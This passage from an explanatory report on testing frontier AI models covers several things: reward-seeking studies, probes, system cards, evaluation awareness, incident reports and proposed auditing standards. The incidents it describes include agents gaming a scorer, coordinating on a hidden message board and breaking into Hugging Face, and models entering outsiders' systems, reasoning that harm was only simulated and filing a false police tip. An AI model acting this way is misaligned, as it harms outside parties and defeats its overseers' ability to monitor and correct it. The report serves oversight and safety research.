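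Højmark and colleagues also looked at choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence over the course of training. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents of any kind.

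To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On all four sets of tasks, the method correctly identified whom the last two models had been trained to please. It succeeded on only one set for the model trained to please users, perhaps because the original model already tended to please the grader and the new training had not fully overcome this.

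The evidence for growing reward-seeking comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The extra training might also have changed the copies in ways the team did not intend. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in another model, they could not easily tell whether the model lacked it or the documents had not had the intended effect.

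### Looking inside the model

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the easiest place to look for signs of bad intentions, but models differ in how much they reveal there. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI found that o3 was typically very explicit when it planned to lie. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception, even when it went on to deceive. In UK AISI's tests, models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

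Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a simple detector, called a probe, to distinguish examples known to contain a certain idea from examples known not to, then run it on new text. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's use of a similar monitor on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, the monitor detected signs that the model was internally representing a grader, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

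A probe of this sort shows that information is present in the model, but not that it affects what the model does. Researchers can test that with a technique called steering, in which they strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic weakened the pattern associated with graders in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its scores in training fell, which is good evidence that the pattern had been influencing its actions.

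Inspecting a model's internals can reveal a problem before it causes visible misbehaviour and can help explain why a model failed a staged scenario. It can't show how often the problem will cause harm. Researchers also need a probe for the right idea, so a clean result doesn't rule out motives they did not think to look for. And they need access to the internals, which outside testers often lack.

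### A published alignment assessment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, combines several of these methods. Its alignment chapter first describes the training meant to give the model good values, then reports tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. One of these offers it a forbidden shortcut during a hard hacking problem. Other tests cover deception about coding work, responses to a broken search tool, and behaviour in realistic work environments. To forecast what would go wrong after release, OpenAI also simulated the model's use on tasks taken from its own staff's work with Codex, its coding tool. Tests like this are less artificial than staged scenarios because the tasks resemble real ones. They are less likely to catch rare failures, such as one that happens once in a million uses.

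Results from AISI and Apollo Research take up roughly the last two pages of the alignment chapter. A separate, longer chapter covers whether people and automated monitors can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the findings that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors, at least when testers instruct them to try.

The card also reports on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone is grading or monitoring it. OpenAI later revised this section to clarify that its figures cover only metagaming in the model's written reasoning, so they leave out anything like the unwritten awareness that Anthropic's monitor found in Opus 4.8.

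OpenAI and AISI reached different conclusions about whether Astra was an improvement. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, whereas Souly and colleagues found it several times more likely to attack outsiders. These findings can both be correct, because OpenAI was summarising many tests and AISI concentrated on one situation that had already caused a real incident. OpenAI's training may also have improved Astra's behaviour mainly in situations similar to OpenAI's own tests. Højmark and colleagues warn more generally that training against observed misbehaviour may teach a model what graders reward in particular settings and leave its underlying preferences unchanged. A company planning to let Astra work unsupervised on security problems would have good reason to give AISI's result more weight than OpenAI's overall finding.

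## What do the tests miss?

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. It found a fourth in August. Its pre-release audits had not shown that the models might do this. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour arose when an exercise looked partly real and partly simulated and had no permitted solution, and that its audits had never combined these conditions.

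The exercises were a common type called capture the flag, in which the model has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

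### Models that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. The usual worry is that a model will behave better in a test and so look safer than it is. Mythos 5 illustrates a different danger, that a model may take less care because it wrongly believes it is in a simulation where nobody can be hurt.

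The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions it in its written reasoning. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran it 150 times. In 82% of the runs, the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It never took a severely harmful action after writing that both the computers and the people were real.

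These figures would be reassuring if the model's statements reliably showed why it acted. Anthropic at first relied on those statements, and said in July that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation after further experiments. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also restarted the original run from various points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

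Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Evaluators can't distinguish biased reasoning from an honest mistake by counting how often a model mentions tests.

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic, but this is difficult when AI models write the messages from simulated people, because the messages often sound AI-written. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs of the same simulation, always after stating that it was fake. They were right, so Anthropic is unsure how worried to be. Tests built from real usage, like OpenAI's simulations of its staff's coding work, contain fewer signs that they are fake, but ordinary work rarely combines an impossible task with an open route into someone else's computer.

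Researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activity, but found only weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Even with full access to the model, Anthropic could not settle whether these mismatches were real.

### When a test becomes a target

A company that finds a fault will usually train the model not to repeat it. If the training closely resembles the test, the score may improve much more than the model's behaviour elsewhere.

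*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), a study of older Claude models, found that training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on a different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training also helped when it used stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Someone who saw only a better test score would not know which kind of training had produced it.

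An obvious remedy is to keep some tests out of training. After the July discoveries, Anthropic built 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning and ran each five times, scoring the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not trained the newer models to do well on this measure, because it was not tracking the behaviour closely at the time. Their improvement is therefore more convincing than a better score on a familiar test would be. However, the older Mythos Preview had averaged about 2.4, better than its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not find a definite cause for Mythos 5's problem. Until the cause is known, it is hard to be sure that the next model won't be worse again.

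A test like this also becomes less informative as developers use it. Anthropic has added tests of these behaviours to its pre-release checks, and OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Both steps are sensible, but they will make good scores on impossible tasks weaker evidence of how models behave in situations outside their training. Testers will need new scenarios, preferably from people who don't train the models.

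### The Hugging Face incident

Testing a model before public release is most useful for preventing harm that would begin with the release. But OpenAI was still testing its models in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public.

The problem began in training on 8 May, when an agent (a copy of a model working on a task with software tools) received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages, asking others for the file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

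On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

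Agents had set up a new message board by the next evening. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

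Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had worked out the required answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of this improved their scores.

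Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. Many of these had also recognised that it was out of bounds.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken in, though it didn't know which model the system used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved, and it publicly acknowledged their role two days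 later.

OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated systems to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. It had such monitors before the incident but had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

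In July, Axios quoted OpenAI's description of the second model as "an even more capable pre-release model", but OpenAI's August report describes it as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. If no release was planned, a requirement to test models before public release would not have applied to it.

Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in even though it was not a customer testing a product. The testing arguably worked for OpenAI, which learned what its models could do before customers had the research model. If OpenAI dropped such tests, it would know less about the models it does release. The better response is to isolate tests more thoroughly and to check models during training, before giving them difficult tasks and powerful tools. Isolation can still fail, however. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about.

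In the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the finding that cheating increased during the research model's training comes from OpenAI alone.

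### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's models reached outsiders without breaking out of anything, because they already had internet access. In the incidents the company found in July and August, a configuration mistake had given them that access. In UK AISI's July incident, the institute had deliberately switched it on, as it did at the time for all its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

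Less dramatic work can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

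In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing in the city. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. The police objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it.

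A better pre-release test of Haiku 4.5 might not have prevented this. The people who set up the job let a model perform invented tasks on real websites, where it would probably eventually fill in a form that somebody would have to read. Anthropic has since stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In August, the company had already introduced an automated check that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

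Such cases can also take months to find. The fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant set. A second search, of about 481 million, found no further cases of similar or greater severity. That is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other break-ins, but the company made decisions about several models before it knew about this one.

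### Short tests and changing systems

Some behaviour appears only after a model has worked for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after the first message on the new board, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. A test that stops after an hour would miss such behaviour, even if testers repeated the test many times.

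In an evaluation period of ten business days, such as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, testers have time for only a few multi-day experiments one after another. If the first reveals a problem, they may not be able to investigate it. Running many copies of the model at once doesn't allow any single run to last longer. Starting a test partway through a task, as UK AISI does, saves time, but testers then have to guess what the model would have done earlier.

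Longer tests would help, but, as with slow laboratory trials, the results may be out of date by the time they arrive because newer models have been released. The UN (2026) announced on 1 July that its scientific panel on AI had found that current safeguards could not keep pace with advancing capabilities.

Test results can also become outdated when the model stays the same but the software around it changes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A business that builds its own product on the same model may use different instructions and tools, so OpenAI's result doesn't show how safe that product is.

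Further training can change a model just as much. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs, so testing the production version did not show how the retrained version would behave. Developers can also encourage cheating by accident, as OpenAI found when it reviewed its research model's training.

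Retesting after every change would deal with this, but developers change their products constantly and full evaluations are slow. They therefore need to decide in advance which changes require new tests. Extra training, new tools and permission to work unsupervised for longer are good candidates.

### What a clean result supports

In the Hugging Face simulation, the retrained Opus 4.8 carried out attacks, which shows that the test can detect the behaviour. The zeros for the other models are therefore some evidence that they don't share it. If no model had ever failed the test, it would be hard to tell whether the models were safe or the test couldn't detect the behaviour.

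The result supports only the conclusion that these versions of the models rarely or never carry out this attack with the instructions, tools and time they had. The retrained model's margin of error, roughly 26% to 52%, is about what 50 runs would give. If the other models also had about 50 runs each, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section rules out only attack rates above about 6%.

A clean result in the Hugging Face simulation does not show that the models will respect other people's systems in general. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but it did severe harm in 82% of runs of the capture-the-flag simulation, which also set a task that could be finished only by forbidden means. A clean result also does not show how hundreds of agents would behave when working together for days, or whether the developer can train and test its next model without harming anyone.

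A company deciding whether to release a model should therefore give more weight to good results across many situations than to a perfect score in one. If tested only on the Hugging Face simulation, Mythos 5 would have looked exactly as safe as Mythos 5.1, but in the other test it did severe harm more than twice as often.

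## What testing standards have been proposed?

Anthropic designed both simulations in which Mythos 5 behaved so differently, and decided how often to run them and what counted as severe harm. Another company could choose differently and publish quite different figures for the same model. A testing standard settles these choices in advance. Industry bodies, government institutes and international organisations have written a good number of standards, but many are still drafts, and most are voluntary. They also deal much more with what a model can do than with whether it will deceive anyone.

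### Guidance from industry and governments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* offers common terms for pre-release tests. It sorts the tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials with human participants) and by objective. Maximal capability evaluations measure the most a model can do, usually before the developer adds safeguards. Safeguard evaluations measure how much harm people could still do with the model once safeguards are in place. The Forum advises repeating them whenever the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. The third category is uplift studies, such as the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

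With these terms, a reader can tell whether two companies ran the same kind of test. But the brief is preliminary and doesn't specify how many questions to ask or how to mark the answers. Although it defines safety evaluations broadly enough to include a model's behaviour, none of its three objectives is to find out how often a model misbehaves of its own accord, so it is unclear where a test of whether a model lies to its user would fit.

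The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency to which CAISI belongs, is writing separate guidance for separate kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A draft on uplift studies followed on 24 November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) inviting comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that US agencies have begun to use in place of AI.)

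Other NIST documents are either narrower or much more general. *Guidelines* (2024) presents draft advice on managing deliberate misuse, last revised in January 2025. *New Report* introduces a finished publication on the statistics of benchmark scores. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment of any AI system, from a statistical model to an agent. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October. Each organisation starts from its own objectives, so two developers could follow the method and produce tests with nothing in common.

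*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, deals mainly with misaligned behaviour. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break through their operator's controls during training or testing without being told to. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. This addresses a real failure, since OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July before it had understood the agents' message board. But the practices concern how to run a test safely, and a developer could follow all ten without learning how often its model lies.

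*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has much more detailed instructions. The network, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK, published the guidance in July for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It built partly on NIST's draft AI 800-2. Under this guidance, evaluators should divide a benchmark into three separate sets of questions: a handful to experiment with, 70–80% for finding the best prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise, they might tune their prompts to the same questions they use for the final score, and so overstate what the model can do.

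The guidance mostly covers capabilities. It explicitly excludes red-teaming, uplift studies and propensity evaluations. Most tests for misaligned behaviour are propensity evaluations.

### International and European standards

Formal standards take longer to develop. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. The overview, published in November 2025, applies existing software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on the risks (ISO/IEC, 2025). A part on verification and validation had reached its final draft in 2026, according to a catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2026).

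The parts closest to frontier testing are further behind. ISO/IEC registered a project on red-teaming in April 2025. According to ISO/IEC, a working group has also prepared a draft on systems that answer written prompts with text. ISO/IEC's summary of the draft mentions safety and red-teaming but not deception. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by SGS, a company that sells certification, still listed both as under development in January.

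In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC writes standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission asked the two organisations for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not on frontier models as such. For frontier models, the EU relies on its Code of Practice. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

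### Two companies test one model for deception

Suppose two companies test the same model for deception. Both ask it for software that is impossible to write, and count how often it claims success. The network's guidance doesn't strictly apply, because the test measures a propensity, but the companies could still use its rules. They could also follow the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends disclosing enough for others to judge a test and, where feasible, repeat it. Their results would be comparable only if five things matched.

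| What has to match | What the documents settle | What they leave to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | International Network: inspect the test items and record what they measure | Which scenarios to use |
| Number of runs | International Network: run each item several times and calculate how many items are needed | The minimum number |
| Elicitation | International Network: record every setting tried and keep the final test items separate | Whether to look for typical or worst behaviour |
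| Scoring | International Network: use the same criteria and graders, and check AI judges against people | What counts as a lie |
| Reporting of failures | International Network: keep full logs and state the margin of error; Canadian AI Safety Institute: disclose as much as possible | Which sensitive details to withhold |

The choice of scenarios can change the reported rate several-fold. Suppose the model makes false claims in 20% of runs when the user mentions a deadline, and in 2% otherwise. A company that mentions a deadline in half of its scenarios will report about 11%, and one that never does will report 2%. Using the same scenarios would solve this, but the network also advises keeping test questions private, since a developer might train its model on them. An outside body could hold the scenarios and run them for both companies, but that would require an organisation as well as a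 written standard.

Even with identical scenarios, one company might do 20 runs and another 200. If the model lies 2% of the time, the first company has a 67% chance of seeing no lies, and the second has a chance of less than 2%. The network's rule about margins of error would help readers see that 20 clean runs are weak evidence, since by the 3/*n* rule they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

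Elicitation is harder to apply to deception tests than to capability tests, where testers want the model's best performance. The equivalent for deception would be to look for the prompts that make the model lie most, which would measure its worst behaviour rather than its typical behaviour. The network recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. Both companies could therefore follow the advice and still produce figures that shouldn't be compared, because one could report an average and the other a worst case.

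The companies then have to choose how to count lies. Suppose each company runs every scenario five times, and the model lies in 10% of runs, independently and regardless of the scenario. A company could report that 10% figure, the share of scenarios with at least one lie (41%, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), or the share in which the model lies in most of the five runs (under 1%). The network accepts any of these measures if it suits the purpose and the evaluator documents it. A standard for deception tests could require all three with almost no extra work, since they can be calculated from the same runs.

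A company might also find that its model lies, retrain it and publish only the last, better result. The network asks evaluators to record discarded settings and to keep logs of both the tested model and the judge, but logs can be kept without being published. UK AISI's list of open questions also includes how flexible report templates should be. Even with a good template, an outsider can't tell from the finished report whether the company has left anything out.

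### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. Its 48 authors include people from METR and Apollo Research, though not all of them endorse every claim. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditor could check.

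| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states, including that it follows its documents and has no undisclosed systems | Possible already |
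| 2, moderate: months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high: several years | All models and their internals; training data; relevant internal communications; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
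| 4, very high: continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and facilities inspected at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

A high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are very poor.

In the deception example, a level 1 auditor would run its own scenarios on the model versions the company supplied. It might discover that the model lies, but probably not that the company had left its worst results out of the system card. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the tested model is the one customers get, and compare the written release procedure with what staff did. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not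 sophisticated fraud.

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matches the best of current practice. Auditors have already tried it, and it provides better evidence than a company's own word. The paper's very rough cost estimate is $300,000 to $600,000. But level 1 conclusions soon go out of date, and they apply to one system, not to the whole company.

That limitation matters most for the leading developers, which have many models in use or in training at once. An auditor who examines only the best-known product may assess that product correctly but still misjudge the company. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after the proposal, is a good example. A level 1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have covered the unreleased research model that most of the agents used. A level 2 auditor, with samples of test logs and details of earlier incidents, would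 have had some chance of finding the message board, but could still have missed it if the relevant logs were not in the sample.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. As an example definition of a leading developer, they suggest any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. They estimate the cost at $1 million or more, which is little for such a company. The larger obstacles in January were protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods. Some developers have since given outsiders deep access in embedded assessments, but the one by Wijk and colleagues lasted six days, whereas level 2 takes months.

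Level 3 is out of reach mainly because the auditor would have to know about every major training run. To rule out secret runs, the company would have to account for its computing power in records it could not have falsified, which is technically difficult. The auditor would also need automated monitoring to detect when a model has changed enough to invalidate earlier findings. And someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors, probably several million dollars a year.

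At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Chips would have to produce proof of what they had computed, and inspectors would destroy a few of them to look for tampering. Several teams would verify the results independently, probably with government involvement. According to the paper, such audits might eventually be needed to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety. It describes level 4 as infeasible today and level 3 as very difficult at best. The dates it gives for both depend on large investments starting soon.

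### Accreditation of auditors

A careless auditor, or one who isn't independent of the company, could make any of these levels worthless. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an accord released by the White House in September calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's safety controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who can be an assessor, but the accord does leave these questions open.

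Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme that certifies auditors at several levels and for particular specialities. They also propose a supervisory body that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to seek out a lenient auditor.

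An auditor paid by a developer still has a reason to please it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. Its proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. This seems better than disclosure alone, though whoever paid for the clearinghouse could also try to influence it.

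The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside organisations that test models, has also drawn up minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency. These cover the terms on which an evaluator works for a developer, so they would help an evaluator publish an unwelcome result about deception but not decide how many test runs to do.

### Set standards now, or wait?

Accredited auditors still need standards to audit against, and the evaluation methods may not be ready. Krywko (2026) writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. By January, ISO and IEC had been working on a red-teaming standard for at least nine months without finishing it, and several generations of models can appear while a standard is in development.

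Early standards could also distort what companies test. The International Network warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to favour tests that a machine can easily mark. Existing guidance is most detailed for such tests. If governments and customers start asking for compliance with it, a developer could earn a good reputation from well-run knowledge tests while doing little about deception. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

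Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, says of present practice that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even an honest developer then has an incentive to prefer tests on which its models do well. The results from these years will also be hard to compare later, because nobody can collect logs that a company didn't keep.

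Standards, like laws, risk entrenching outdated methods mainly when they name particular tests. Keeping logs, stating the number of runs and checking an AI judge against human judgments are unlikely to become mistakes as AI advances. Standards bodies could require those practices now and leave the test scenarios to evaluators, who would keep them private and replace them often. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and a standard could treat old scenarios the same way.

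Even modest requirements would burden small evaluators, which have to choose between more runs, better judges and more thorough reading of transcripts. The network has not settled which should come first when money is short. For a deception test, reading transcripts should probably come first, because 1,000 runs are of little use if the judge can't detect lies.

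## What do the companies' safety frameworks promise?

While common standards remain voluntary or unfinished, a developer's own safety framework largely determines which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven include measures against theft of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the company would hold back a release, and eight state when it would halt development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests, so the other five companies could keep all their promises while using tests that underestimate what their models can do.

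The frameworks most often cover the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Fewer companies include the risk of a model deceiving its developer.

Several notable developers are missing from METR's list, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China and Mistral in France. Twenty companies had by then promised to publish a framework by signing the Seoul commitments, so at least eight of them, including Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, had not published one.

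### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 and still listed that version as the latest in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table describes the versions that METR compared in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

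| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (8 July 2026) | 2 (15 April 2025) | 3.0 (as of December 2025) | As of December 2025 | As of December 2025 |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
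| Thresholds | Four, described in words | "High" and "Critical" for each risk | The least a model would need to be able to do to cause severe harm | Moderate, high and critical, by how much the model helps an attacker | Mostly benchmark scores |
| When tests are run | For reports every 3–6 months, and for any much more capable public model | Before release and during development | On a stated timetable | On a stated timetable | No timetable |
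| Misalignment | Has its own threshold | Discussed, but not one of the three tracked risks | Has its own thresholds | Not among the listed risks | Part of loss of control |
| Outside review | Compulsory in narrow cases | Some outside oversight intended | Some outside oversight intended | Some outside oversight intended | Some outside oversight intended |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company; an internal advisory group approves the descriptions of threats | The company | The company | The company |
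| If a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic takes the measures planned for it, with no general duty to pause | High: no release until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development | At the critical level, development stops if Meta can't reduce the risk | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release but not development |

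A framework offers no protection against risks it leaves out. A Meta model that often lied to its users would not cross any of Meta's thresholds. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that the company removed its references to cyber operations in February without explaining why, perhaps because it thought such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The lack of a threshold helps explain why the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview over the model's hacking ability.

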